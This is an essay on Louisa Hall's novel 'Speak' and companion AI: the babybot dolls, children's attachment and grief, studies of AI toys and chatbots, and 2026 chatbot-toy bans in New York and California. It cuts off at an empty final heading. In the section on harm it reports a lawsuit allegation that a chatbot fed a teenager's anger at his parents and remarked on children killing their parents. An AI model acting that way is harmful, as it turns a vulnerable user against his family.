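# The babybots in Louisa Hall's novel "Speak" and companion AI

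## The novel, its inventor and its dolls

*Speak* is a novel by the American writer Louisa Hall about the invention, spread and destruction of the babybot, a doll with senses and artificial intelligence. Children raise the dolls, talk to them and love them so completely that the state bans and confiscates them. The children then fall ill, and the inventor, Stephen Chinn, goes to prison for life. Ecco published the book in the United States in July 2015, some years before chatbots could hold a long conversation. The babybot now reads as a fictional case of companion AI, a chatbot, toy or robot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship.

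Hall, born in Philadelphia in 1982, is a poet and novelist. The University of Iowa's *Writing Matters Podcast* (2023) introduces her as an associate professor of English with four novels. *Speak*, her second, grew partly out of her own experience. In NPR's *If Robots Speak, Will We Listen*, she recalls that schoolmates teased her for talking like a robot, and says she has wondered ever since whether machines "were just having trouble acting human". In the novel, she has Chinn's classmates turn him away from a lunch table for the same reason. Michael Schaub, in NHPR's *'Speak' Asks Hard Questions About Communication And Technology* (2015), thought "masterpiece" was almost an understatement, while Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Speak* called the book "strangely static" and dismissed it as a long complaint about children and their devices.

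### Five voices and a sixth

The book opens with a numbered list of five voices, each with its own kind of document. Chinn writes a memoir in a Texas prison. Gaby White, a thirteen-year-old who has lost her babybot, types to a chat program called MARY3. Karl and Ruth Dettman, a computer scientist and a historian who both escaped the Nazis, write letters as their marriage fails in the 1960s. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed judging machine intelligence by conversation, writes to the mother of a school friend who died. Mary Bradford, also thirteen, keeps a diary in 1663 as she sails to Massachusetts with her beloved dog and a husband she did not choose. Turing is the only historical figure among the five.

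Eva, Gaby's babybot, speaks first and last in *Speak* (Hall, 2015). In the prologue, she lies in a pile of other dolls on a truck heading west from Houston into the desert. Her power is fading, and when it runs out she will no longer be able to retrieve any words. Meanwhile, she reviews what she has stored.

Eva, the babybot and the only machine among the narrators, was a late addition to the book. Hall told The Rumpus (2015) that she had wanted to order the voices by an algorithm, partly because she wondered how a computer might write a novel. Her algorithm combined the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, with the sestina, a poem whose end words rotate in a fixed order. Once she had written everything in its proper place, she decided that the story would not come alive unless she broke the pattern. She rearranged the sequence slightly, let Ruth Dettman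 answer her husband, and gave Eva a voice.

### From a diary to a doll

The doll connects the novel's voices, because nearly all of them end up inside it. The oldest source is Bradford's diary, which Ruth Dettman finds in a library archive some three centuries later and publishes in an edition of her own. Her husband, Karl, has meanwhile written MARY, a program that holds a conversation. Hall modelled Karl on Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the real program ELIZA, and she explains how ELIZA worked in The Wild Detectives' *The pursuit of substantial language (and the chances of not finding it)*. ELIZA imitated a Rogerian therapist, who reflects a patient's words back to them, by turning whatever a person typed into a question. MARY works the same way, and such a program can keep someone talking with little information about them.

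Ruth wants MARY to know more. She feeds it Bradford's diary and also has in mind the diary of a sister who died in the Holocaust. She hopes her sister might get another chance at life if the program could hold her words. The program would need memory to do this, and Karl refuses to add it. Like Weizenbaum, he has come to think it dishonest for a machine to tell people that it understands them. Ian Hunter's *Speak by Louisa Hall* describes Ruth begging and Karl refusing until they are strangers to each other. The second version, MARY2, does get memory, but reviewers differ on who deserves credit. Katie Strong's *AI and the Rise of Babybots* credits the couple jointly with MARY2, while BookPeople's *The Unspoken in Louisa Hall's Speak* (2015) credits Karl with its language and Ruth with its memory. According to Strong, MARY2 can recite whole personal histories, including Bradford's.

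Chinn comes to this program decades later. He is a Silicon Valley prodigy who made his name with a matchmaking site, and he wants a companion for his daughter, Ramona. He creates MARY3 by adding what Strong lists as empathy, error and personality to MARY2's memory, then puts it into a doll. He is the only contributor to the program who set out to make a toy. Turing's more distant contribution is the idea, which Karl takes up, that a machine might carry a particular person's mind, and Turing is thinking of his dead friend.

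The novel also contains a "seduction equation", a formula for good conversation in which each remark builds on the two before it, as Fibonacci numbers do. Hall told The Wild Detectives that she liked the sequence because it looks backward in order to move forward and so could learn from its past. Her description also fits what memory added to MARY, since the first program could only rephrase the last remark, while its successors could draw on everything they had heard.

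This ancestry has led some readers to treat the book as a theory of machine minds. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Hall, Louisa*, the AIs reach "something like self-consciousness" because consciousness comes from storytelling, not calculation. Hall has encouraged this idea by calling books a form of AI, machines that hold a person's pattern of thought. She was finishing a dissertation on seventeenth-century literature, and found that its writers talked about books in much the same way. Eva's prologue shows that the doll is made of stories, but Hall lets her sound doubtful that they make her conscious. Eva thinks of the people whose words she carries as the family that raised her, present in every word she speaks. She also describes her answers as "selected from memory according to a formula", and adds that there is "little evidence of real comprehension".

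### How one doll differs from another

Gaby has no such doubts, and when MARY3 introduces itself, she calls it a "chatterbot" and insists that the babybots were different because each one was unique. MARY3 replies that it is unique in the same way, and its explanation is the fullest account of how the dolls work.

Every babybot in both generations of the product started with MARY3's conversation program and the same "corpus of basic responses". Eva, a babybot, describes the effect of this shared material. She has lived across centuries and sailed thousands of oceans in memory, "though not in experience", and her programming selects which of her many voices suits the moment. Schaub quotes MARY3 telling Gaby that humans who want to be liked also select a voice, and adding, "I have more voices to select from."

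The dolls also have programmed errors on top of the common stock. Every three years an algorithm introduces what MARY3 calls "non-catastrophic error" into the conversational program, and the missteps that follow make each copy a little less like the others. At that rate, a doll that stayed with one child for twelve years would go through about four rounds. Chinn's dolls therefore get part of their character from errors that do not stop them. There is some irony in this, since he writes that he loved computers as a boy because a careful programmer could make a program with no errors at all, and because a program with an error simply stopped.

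Gaby asks whether a few such mistakes are the whole difference between MARY3 and her babybot. MARY3 then has to add another difference, memory. A child who adopted a babybot "filled her memory", and the doll responded to that child, whereas MARY3 and Gaby are talking for the first time. Memory seems to matter most, because a child adds to it every day, while errors arrive every third year and nobody chooses them. It also explains how both speakers can be right. MARY3 is unique in the way the babybots were, since its history differs from that of any other copy, but Gaby is not in that history, and she could not be in any new doll's history either, however good its program.

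The babybots also had senses, which MARY3 lacks. Eva watches the landscape through a gap in the side of the truck and feels something soft against her ankle. These senses let a doll take part in what a child did. Chinn remembers that Ramona "ran with her doll so her doll could feel movement".

Each babybot combines a shared program with its own past. The program survives the ban, because MARY3 is still running and answering questions, but the past is stored in a doll whose battery is dying.

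### The legal line

Gaby spots the oddity herself and asks why MARY3 is not banned too, if it is related to the babybots. Its answer, in the transcript that Hall presents as a trial exhibit, gives the law's two grounds. The babybots counted as "illegally lifelike" because their minds were "within a 10% deviation from human thought" and because they could also process sensory information. MARY3 belongs to another category, the "Non-Living Artificial Thinking Device", and remains legal. (Eva's own term for the dolls' status is "excessively lifelike".)

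Yet MARY3 has just told Gaby that, in a Turing test, it was "indistinguishable from a human control 91% of the time". In such a test, a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The 91% figure isn't comparable with the 10% limit, because it measures how often a machine passes for a person, while the limit is a distance between two minds, which MARY3 gives no method for measuring. Hall may still have wanted readers to notice that 91% is 9 points short of 100, which would put MARY3 just inside the limit if the figures were comparable.

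A better argument is that MARY3 and the babybots share the same conversational software, stock of responses and schedule of errors. If that software put the dolls within 10% of human thought, it is hard to see how it could leave MARY3 far outside that range. That leaves the second ground, the senses and the body that carries them. Someone defending the law could reply that a mind which has seen and touched things thinks more like a human one, so the dolls were closer on the first ground as well. That may be so, but then both grounds depend on the senses.

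Reviewers confuse MARY3 with the babybots. Rebecca Foster, in *Speak by Louisa Hall*, credits the Turing-test score to the dolls and rounds it to 90%. Hunter writes that Gaby talks to her babybot, and Strong that she talks to the replacement, the less capable doll that children received after the confiscation. The mistake is easy to make because MARY3 first tells Gaby that if she had a babybot, "that's me", and takes this back only when she objects that there are none left.

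The line makes some sense, because a doll that can feel gives a child something to look after, and nobody can hold a chat program. But when Chinn recalls passing Ramona's bedroom door, he remembers overhearing conversation, which the law leaves alone. The ban does not seem to depend on danger either. BookPeople observe that the state in the novel bans a toy for being too lifelike, when drones and automated trading systems might look like more obvious targets. In Chinn's memoir, a fellow inmate ran a pyramid scheme with a fleet of robotic traders that used Chinn's speech function and had no programming for moral distinctions.

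Hall told NPR that if something might be alive, "the best thing to do is assume that it is", a view she takes from Turing. In her novel, by contrast, the more lifelike a machine is, the stronger the legal case for destroying it.

### The order of events

The future chapters take place in a Texas that is losing its coast to the sea and its rivers to drought. Families have sold their transport rights and moved inland to walled developments. Chinn makes the first babybot for Ramona, and by the time she is in third grade her classmates have dolls too. Gaby, thirteen in 2035, says that girls like her had theirs "from the start", so sales must go back to the first half of the 2020s. Ramona gives up her own doll at eleven.

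After the ban, trucks carry the dolls to a hangar in the desert, where their batteries run down, and the children receive replacements. The children then begin to stutter and later to freeze, the novel's word for stiffening and slowly losing movement and sensation. Some reviewers reverse this order. In Bookreporter's review of *Speak*, the state confiscates the dolls after people connect a strange illness with them, and the Publishers Weekly review on Apple Books' *Speak* page calls the babybot a doll "banned for causing mysterious ailments". But in Gaby's account, her best friend began to stutter right after getting her replacement, Gaby followed about a week later, and they were the third and fourth cases at their school. At that school, at least, the illness came after the confiscation and cannot have been the reason for it.

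When Gaby chats with MARY3, she has not spoken aloud for over a month and has spent eleven days in quarantine. Chinn's lawyers submit the transcript in *State of Texas v. Stephen Chinn*, in an exhibit dated 12 November 2035. Chinn starts his memoir in August 2040 in the state prison at Texarkana, where he takes his turn at one of six old computers. He sometimes dreams there that his dolls are marching out of the desert to take revenge.

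Most of what a thriller would show happens between the documents. Strong notes that Hall leaves out the height of the craze, the decision to remove the dolls and Chinn's arrest, and barely describes the removal itself. Kirkus Reviews complains for the same reason that the action takes place offstage and the characters only mull it over afterwards. These gaps also make the ban harder to judge. Readers learn of the craze from a father's regrets and of the law from a chatbot's reply to a sick child, and they do not hear the debate in which somebody settled on 10%.

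## Attachment and dependence

Gaby, who is thirteen, tells MARY3 that no adult can understand what the confiscation of her babybot did to her. She concedes that some adults may have lost children, but only "later on in their lives", whereas girls like her had theirs "from the start". She is talking about a doll, but she means the comparison literally: "We've been parents for as long as we can remember."

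### The child as the parent

In most fiction about robots and care, the robot is the caregiver. Amelia DeFalco's *Reading Robots* (2025) discusses *Speak* alongside two films of that kind. In *I Am Mother*, a machine grows a girl in an artificial womb and raises her, and in *Robot and Frank*, a machine looks after an old burglar whose memory is failing. In *Speak*, girls care for robot dolls instead. Hall told NPR that the girls start raising the dolls while still babies themselves, teaching and nurturing them and watching them develop. She wanted to imagine the childhood of someone "so responsible for a life" at that age, and decided that such children would be "mature beyond their years".

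Gaby says that her generation "never felt lonely" and "didn't need communities". These claims sound less like bravado when her relationship with her babybot is compared to parenthood. Many people with a small child could say something similar, since they are seldom alone and have little time for clubs. For Gaby's own parents, belonging to a community was "the greatest thing", and the reason they moved to a development. The school therapists diagnose her generation with Peer Bonding Issues, a term she finds stupid. In her view, she had a perfectly good bond until adults took her babybot away.

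She also says that girls like her "never knew how to live without taking care of our bots", which suggests that she misses looking after someone more than she misses company. This may explain why the bond is so strong, though Hall never sets it out as a theory. A child can tire of a toy that entertains her, but a babybot's memory is the child's own work, and losing the doll means losing years of that work.

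### Three things in one bond

Gaby's account mixes three things that can occur separately. Attachment is a lasting emotional bond with a particular person or thing, whose loss causes distress. Dependence is relying on something so much that one functions badly without it. Displacement happens when a bond with a machine crowds out human friends. Someone may be unable to cross town without a phone map but feel nothing for the map. A dog owner may grieve for months and still go to work every morning. Television can take up evenings that people once spent with friends, though few would mourn a particular set.

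Attachment is the easiest of these to find in the novel. Gaby calls the dolls "the most important thing in our lives". Her best friend fell ill straight after getting a new one, so a new doll could not replace the old one.

Nearly all the evidence for dependence comes from after the ban, when the girls stop functioning. Gaby reports no trouble before the ban, and Chinn remembers his daughter's schooldays as untroubled. This is to be expected, because a person who relies heavily on something can look well as long as she has it. A parent watching a contented child with a babybot would therefore have had no easy way to tell a strong attachment from dependence.

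It is harder to judge whether the dolls displaced human relationships. Bookreporter says they took the place of these relationships for a generation of American girls in a devastated environment, but the environment may matter as much as the dolls, since a doll can hardly displace friends whom a child had no way to visit. Families without transport rights cannot go far, and even before the quarantine, Gaby's world consisted of one development with "same cul-de-sacs, same stores, same brand-new school".

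Chinn offers another explanation in a passage that Strong quotes. The parents blame him because their daughters found the dolls "more human than you", and he asks whether the parents might be at fault "for being too mechanical". He has every reason to shift the blame, but he has a point that a child may turn to a machine because the people around her have already withdrawn.

When the interviewer for The Rumpus called Gaby unlikable and wondered if she stood for the threat of dependence on AI, Hall replied that she had been unlikable in the same way at thirteen, "simultaneously intensely alienated and obsessed with fitting in". She guessed that this isolation would be worse for a girl growing up when people are more cut off from each other and more constantly in touch. She also remembered moments of "such pleasant loneliness" from that age, and wondered whether they still exist when a teenager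 can always check where her friends are. Gaby, who boasts that she has never felt lonely, may not have had much practice at being alone.

Gaby's best friend is evidence that the dolls did not simply replace people. Gaby calls her "the only one who understands me". She says that after the confiscation, girls like her did badly in support groups and, if anything, "chose a single person to care for". The dolls did not destroy her capacity for friendship, but they seem to have led her to want one friend whom she can look after without needing to talk much. "When we're with each other, our minds fit together," Gaby says. DeFalco argues that the fit between child and doll was so smooth that the frictions of other relationships became intolerable. The girls' difficulties in support groups support this argument. The best friend is either a counterexample or a human replacement for Gaby's babybot.

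### Ramona's doll and Murray Weeks

Chinn makes the case against his own invention by comparing two childhood friendships, his with a boy called Murray Weeks and his daughter's with her doll. Murray found Chinn crying in the back of the school wood shop after other children had kept him from their lunch table for talking like a robot. "You're not a robot," Murray told him, and shared lunch with him. Murray was bullied too, and both boys loved the programming language Turbo Pascal. On Friday nights they programmed in Murray's basement until they finished an algorithm in the morning.

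Other children meant little to Ramona and so "had no power to distress her", and they were busy with their own dolls. She and her doll never fought. "They were perfect for each other," Chinn writes in the novel, and he calls the doll "a softly blurred mirror that I held up to her face". By contrast, he describes his own friendship with Murray as "a thing of the world" and traces it to wood chips, nylon and hard-boiled eggs.

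This doesn't quite amount to a plain argument for human friends over machines, because the boys' friendship centered on a computer. They met over a programming language and spent their weekends, as Chinn puts it, "at the altar of Alan Turing's Intelligent Machine", and during school he longed for Murray's computer. Their friendship was also about as closed as Ramona's with her doll. Each child had one companion, and Chinn admits that his bond with Murray had the intensity of friendships "developed in vacuums". He doesn't mention any quarrels with Murray either, so the absence of fights cannot be what was wrong with the doll.

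A likelier difference is that Murray had a life of his own. He had a mother and bullies of his own, and he could have kept his lunch to himself. Ramona's doll had no lunch to share and no other friend to prefer. Its character came largely from what she had put into it, which is presumably why Chinn thinks of a mirror. Another difference is that Chinn needed Murray because other children had hurt him. He seems to suspect that Ramona, whom nobody could hurt, never had a reason to look for a friend like Murray.

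That may be true, but it is a hard thing to wish on a child. Many children who cry alone at school have nobody come to comfort them, and the young Chinn might have been glad of a babybot. He is also an unreliable judge of his own boyhood, since he describes that October afternoon as "now edged in gold" and says that remembering Murray does him good in prison.

The mirror is an odd image, given what Ramona did with her doll. Her father writes that she "learned for the sake of her doll" and ran so that it could feel movement. Chinn may be right that the doll reflected her, but it also led her to do things for the sake of something she did not regard as herself.

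The adult Ramona is the best evidence in the book against reading it as a simple warning. Chinn calls her "as caring a person as I've ever known" and says she visits the sick children. He had intended the babybots to show children how much more human they were than a digital doll, and when he talks to her he thinks that perhaps he succeeded. His view should be discounted somewhat, because he is her father and is defending his life's work. He also says that she emerged remarkable "from that loss", so he may be crediting the loss of the doll rather than the doll itself. Ramona is also only one child. But if Hall had wanted only to warn readers, she could have made the first child to grow up with a babybot cold or helpless.

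Ramona and Gaby therefore suggest two theories of what caring for a machine does to a child. Years of attending to a doll may be practice that makes a girl good at attending to people. Or they may make her worse at it, because people are harder to care for than the doll was. Both could happen, in different children or in the same one.

### Whether the bond is a deception

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and was the model for Karl Dettman, would probably have objected to the babybots however well the children turned out. Hall described two of his worries to NPR. He thought it was dishonest for a machine to say that it understands a person or feels their pain, because he believed it could do neither. He was also troubled by stories of women in his lab who fell in love with the program and stayed all night answering its questions and telling it their darkest secrets, when they could have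 been forming honest relationships with people. These worries are separate. Claiming to understand the women would have been dishonest even if they had dozens of friends, and they would still have missed out on human company if the program had kept reminding them that it understood nothing.

Hall takes up the complaint about dishonesty in Gaby's chat with MARY3, which tells her at once that it is a program. Later Gaby says that when nobody talks to her, she feels like a little balloon floating over everyone's heads. "I know how you feel," MARY3 answers. "I can only respond." It adds that when she isn't talking to it, it is only waiting, and Gaby doesn't reply. So a program can disclose what it is and still claim fellow feeling a few minutes later. The claim is less clearly false than Weizenbaum would have it, because a program that waits for someone to type does have something in common with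 a girl alone in her room.

Hall sympathizes more with Turing. She recalls an early objection to artificial intelligence, that a machine cannot count as living unless it can write a sonnet out of "feelings actually felt". In her telling, Turing asked how anyone can know that another person actually feels anything. A child who makes fun of a classmate cannot check whether the classmate hurts in the same way, and has to assume it. Hall also argues from history that whenever people have declared some being unnatural or not fully alive, "we've been terribly, terribly wrong". She concludes that people should treat what might be alive as alive.

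The rule rests on a judgement about which mistake is worse. If a babybot can suffer and people deny it, they have left millions of suffering beings to run down in a desert. If it can't suffer and people are kind to it anyway, they seem to have wasted only some kindness. But the second mistake can also do harm, as it did to the women in Weizenbaum's lab, who gave a machine their nights and confidences. More importantly, the rule covers how people should treat a machine, while Weizenbaum objected to what a machine should tell people. A person could consistently refuse to scrap a babybot and also refuse to let its maker program it to say "I love you".

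Eva makes no such claim in the prologue. She remembers Gaby plainly: "I lay in one child's arms. She said my name and I answered." Hall gives no sign there of whether Eva loved Gaby back.

DeFalco explains the bond using the idea of an affordance from design theory, which means what an object makes possible for a particular user, as a chair makes sitting possible for someone who can bend at the knees. A babybot gives a child the chance to be a carer. In DeFalco's phrase, the dolls "give care by receiving it". If she is right, the bond need not depend on a lie about the doll's feelings, because part of its value lies in what the child does. But Weizenbaum could answer that carers generally believe they are helping someone. Ramona ran so that her doll could feel movement. If the doll's sensors registered the motion but nothing felt it, her reason for running was mistaken, even if the exercise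 was good for her.

DeFalco also thinks the body is decisive. She argues that the chat program alone had no such hold over children, and that the profound bond came only when engineers put it into something that could sense and be held. People in Weizenbaum's lab reportedly fell in love with ELIZA, which had no body, and this complicates her view. The women there were adults, though, whereas Gaby had her doll from infancy. Because the babybots had bodies and were also given to children early, the novel doesn't show which made the attachment so deep.

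### Research on children and adults

Companies now sell AI toys as learning companions or friends, and researchers have begun to watch what children do with them. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a year-long project led by Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre. They published their findings in March 2026, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). They surveyed early-years educators, held workshops with practitioners and charity leaders, and filmed 14 children at London children's centres meeting a soft toy called Gabbo for the first time. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns* reports that the children were between three and five and that Gabbo's chatbot came from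 OpenAI.

Children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it, and one proposed hide-and-seek. Many parents and educators worried about one-sided relationships. One practitioner described a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't", which is roughly Weizenbaum's objection applied to young children. Goodacre cautioned that the affection might simply reflect vivid imaginations. Children hug ordinary teddy bears too, and a first meeting is too short to show a lasting bond, so the study found signs of affection but could not establish attachment in the full sense. It did not measure dependence. Goodacre also fears that children may tell the toy about feelings they would otherwise have taken to an adult.

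Gabbo talked over children, mistook parents' voices for theirs, and visibly frustrated several of the children. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard and said it was "a happy little bot". When a five-year-old said "I love you", it answered with a reminder to follow the guidelines provided. On this evidence, a doll as frictionless as Ramona's is still fiction, though being misheard by a toy is not the kind of friction Chinn was nostalgic for.

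The best evidence on dependence comes from adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized experiment with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned people to use a chatbot by text or voice and to hold different kinds of conversation with it. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

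The assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse in every condition. The researchers randomized the kind of use and not the amount, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. Lonely people may well talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment also cannot show how they would have fared without one. Their use was modest by the standards of the novel. Participants averaged about eleven messages a day for a month, whereas a girl like Gaby talked to her doll for most of her childhood.

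Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, studied chatbots built for companionship, such as Replika, with which people have reported friendships and romances. They examined anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in a thing, as the link between using such a chatbot and its social effects. If anthropomorphism is that link, people who follow Hall's rule and treat the machine as alive will see their social lives change most, for better or worse.

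None of these researchers tested the novel's most distinctive idea, that looking after a machine deepens the bond with it. Gabbo's designers don't seem to have had this idea in mind. When a three-year-old offered the toy an imaginary present, it said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. Anecdotes suggest that other robots can make people want to care for them. In Sapiens' *The Rise of Emotional Robots*, White, a Berlin researcher who studies emotion and technology, is surprised to feel that a slumped robot called Pepper needs "help and care".

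Julie Carpenter, who studies people's relationships with robots, collects more such cases in *Press coverage*, a long list of articles on her website. It includes an essay Hall wrote for MIT Technology Review in October 2017, *How We Feel About Robots That Feel*, and dozens of headlines about soldiers who gave their bomb-disposal and battlefield robots nicknames, awards and funerals. If the headlines are accurate, adults can become strongly attached even to robots that don't talk. The entry closest to the babybots is a Rest of World report from August 2025. It describes ChatGPT-powered dolls in the form of seven-year-olds that have taken over some of the work of caring for elderly people, who treat them like grandchildren.

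A fair test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give one group a doll that asks for help and has to learn things from its owner, give another group an otherwise identical doll that helps and teaches its owner, and compare how attached people were after a few months. They would also need to ask about friends, since people may become more attached to a doll without becoming less attached to other people.

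## The ban and the harm of taking a companion away

Gaby types to MARY3 because she can no longer speak. Chinn's lawyers use the transcript to rebut one of the charges against him, but it is also a patient's account of an illness. Hall reveals that account in pieces as the program keeps asking questions.

### Gaby's illness

Adults took Gaby's babybot sometime in the previous year. When MARY3 asks whether she got a replacement, she refuses to answer. Her best friend did get one, and the stuttering began then, first in the friend and about a week later in Gaby. They could get stuck on a single word for twenty minutes. Girls flinched as soon as they knew they had to talk, and trying harder made it worse. Gaby says that she and her friend eventually gave up, and that "no one was listening anyway."

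Then her body stiffened, first her face, then her neck and her legs. It hurts until she loses feeling. She can't smell, can barely taste, and expects her arms to stiffen next. She thinks her mind is going numb too. Forty-seven girls at her school are freezing up, and so are two boys, though she suspects the boys are faking.

The quarantine began a few weeks into the outbreak and cut Gaby off from her friend, whom she isn't allowed even to email. She repeats her friend's phone number to herself every night but can hardly remember how the girl sounded before the stutter. Sometimes Gaby thinks it would be fine never to see her again. MARY3 calls the friend "the second person you've lost in a year", which counts the doll as a person, and Gaby doesn't object.

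The dates she gives help to separate the effects of the quarantine from those of the confiscation. She has been silent for over a month and the quarantine is eleven days old, so she stopped speaking nearly three weeks before it began. She lost the use of her legs only after the quarantine had confined her to the house, and she says that this loss shrank her world to one room. The quarantine may have made her worse by taking away the one person she had left to care for. Or the illness may simply have followed its usual course, since she describes the order of symptoms as "how it works".

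### Withdrawal, grief or contagion

One explanation for Gaby's illness is withdrawal from an addiction. Her symptoms are physical, they began after she lost the doll, and she admits that girls like her could not live without looking after one. But a weaker substitute normally eases withdrawal, as a nicotine patch does for a smoker, and her friend fell ill just after the substitute arrived. Withdrawal also tends to pass, but Gaby keeps getting worse.

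Bereavement better explains the friend's response to the replacement doll. Few people would try to console a grieving parent with a different child, and a doll that did not know her may have convinced the friend that the old one was gone. Gaby also describes her mornings as a mourner might. She wakes having forgotten that "they're gone" and remembers before she is out of bed, which she calls the opposite of waking from a bad dream. New Hampshire Public Radio's review calls the children "bereft". Grief explains the paralysis in the legs less well, because it can leave people numb and exhausted but doesn't usually paralyze them in a fixed order.

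The remaining explanation is mass psychogenic illness, in which real physical symptoms spread through a group under stress without an infection or poison causing them. Hall told NPR that she took the idea from a New York Times Magazine story about girls in New York State who stuttered, froze and twitched. People there first suspected a pollutant but eventually settled on what she calls "a kind of psychological contamination".

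The outbreak was in Le Roy, a small town in the west of the state. Starting in the autumn of 2011, about twenty people there, nearly all girls at the same school, developed tics and jerking movements. Neurologists diagnosed conversion disorder, in which distress produces physical symptoms, and regarded the cluster as a mass psychogenic illness. Most of the girls improved over the following year.

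Much of Gaby's story fits this pattern. The illness runs through a school, affects girls almost exclusively, and passes between best friends within about a week. The flinching fits too, since it shows that the expectation of speaking was enough to set off the trouble. People with a psychogenic illness have real symptoms, but they often face the same suspicion that Gaby has about the boys. However, the cluster is weaker evidence than it looks. The girls presumably lost their dolls at about the same time, so they could have fallen ill together without catching anything from each other.

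The symptoms may be the best clue. Chinn describes the children as "turning more robotic than the robots they loved". More exactly, they resemble robots running down. Eva expects that when her power goes "there will be no reason to speak". When Gaby is asked about her silence, she answers, "There's no reason. Who would I talk to?" People in psychogenic outbreaks tend to develop symptoms they have seen or been led to expect, and these girls knew their dolls were losing speech, movement and sensation in the desert.

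The novel probably needs both grief and contagion to explain the sickness. Losing the babybots puts the girls under stress, and the symptoms then spread among them at school. Hall told NPR that the sickness results from losing a "central, formative, crucial character" and that it was inspired by an epidemic among girls under strain. On this reading, the quarantine was risky. Even if the officials had an infection in mind, isolation might have helped, because doctors often advise separating patients in a psychogenic outbreak. But it was also a further loss for girls whose trouble began with losing their babybots.

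### What the children's suffering proves

The court saw evidence of children stuttering and stiffening, and Chinn apologizes for his part in it. He also reminds his readers that they "chose to destroy" the dolls. He has a point, since the dolls were confiscated before the symptoms began.

It does not show that the dolls were harmless, though. Trouble can follow the loss of something helpful, as when a child falls without her crutches, or of something that was probably doing harm, as when a drinker stops and begins to shake. The timing alone does not show whether a babybot was more like the crutches or the alcohol. To find out, one would have to compare the sick girls with similar children who never had a doll and with others who kept theirs, but the confiscation made the second comparison impossible.

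The illness also doesn't prove that the ban was wrong. Removal hurts children who already have dolls, while any benefit goes mostly to children who don't have one yet, and there will be more of those every year. If the dolls keep children from making friends, a legislator might accept a hard year for one generation to spare the next. But that argument supports stopping sales much more than it supports collecting the dolls already in use, because Texas could have stopped sales and let girls like Gaby outgrow their babybots.

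Ramona's case suggests that outgrowing a babybot would still have hurt. Her father writes that when she gave up her doll, she "relinquished everything" and stepped into a world "where she was a stranger". He does not make clear how freely she gave it up, but he never mentions her freezing.

### Real companions that disappeared

The closest real counterpart to the trucks carrying the babybots into the desert is a business failure. Embodied, an American company, sold a talking robot called Moxie for about $800 to families with children between five and ten. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing after losing a round of funding, and that Moxie would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Unlike the babybots, Moxie was not judged too lifelike or taken from people's homes. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children, and later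 released software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a computer at home.

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November, and it limited their daily time in the meantime. Gaby describes no such tapering. A gradual cut should help if the main danger is withdrawal, but if it is grief, the notice might matter more because it gave teenagers a chance to say goodbye. Testing either idea would require asking the same teenagers how they were doing before and after the change, and comparing them with others who had never used the service.

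The most useful study, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, concerns adults. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed the chatbot's erotic role-play, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. The study drew on users' reactions to the change and a series of experiments. People who saw a break in the companion's identity tended to mourn the companion more and to value the new version less relative to the original. Users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

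Gaby's friend resembles the study's participants. A replacement that talks and looks much like the original can make things worse because it invites comparison. The study can't show whether a child would react more strongly than these adults, and it measured mourning, not illness. The Replika users also had a remedy that Hall's girls lack, since the company soon restored the old version for existing customers.

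In a Texas case, unlike Gaby's, the harm allegedly began while the child still had the companion. *SB 867* (2026), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an autistic boy of 17 who grew attached to a chatbot, withdrew from his family and lost about 20 pounds. His parents then tried to limit his use. When he told the chatbot, it reportedly replied that it was sometimes not surprised by news of children killing their parents. These are allegations from a lawsuit, but on this account the chatbot encouraged his anger at his parents for restricting it, whereas Eva, on her truck, does not complain about Gaby's parents.

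### Bans that stop at the shop

California and New York have both banned AI toys. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 24 November 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids anyone to make, exchange, hold for sale, distribute or sell a "chatbot toy" in the state, meaning a children's toy with a built-in AI companion. It uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products for play by children aged 12 or younger.

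The ban takes effect on 22 February 2027, the ninetieth day after signing, and expires five years later. *New York’s chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* (2026) points out that it therefore does not affect Christmas presents in 2026. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt.

California acted first, with a statute that became law on 10 September 2026 and covers toys for children under 16 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867*, 2026). *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) describes it as a pause in sales. The text gives no starting date, so under California's usual rule the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It expires on 1 January 2031. People who have suffered an injury enforce the law by suing for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The California Retailers Association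 had asked for shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold such toys, but the final text doesn't include that condition.

Neither law takes a toy from a child who already owns one. California prohibits possession only "with intent to sell or exchange", though GovBuddy's summary lists "possession" among the prohibited acts. New York prohibits only forms of making and trading. A girl can keep her talking bear and go on talking to it, although under the plain wording of either law her parents could not sell it second-hand.

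This is the main difference from the novel, and it means the laws would not directly cause an illness like Gaby's. The toys could still stop working, though. Many of them depend on a company's servers, as Moxie did, and a company that can no longer sell toys has less reason to pay for those servers. Neither law requires a maker to keep old toys running or to warn families before it switches them off. Legislators concerned about harm like Gaby's might want to add such requirements, since a child is unlikely to care whether she lost her toy because of an official or a bankruptcy.

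### Unsafe talk and lifelikeness

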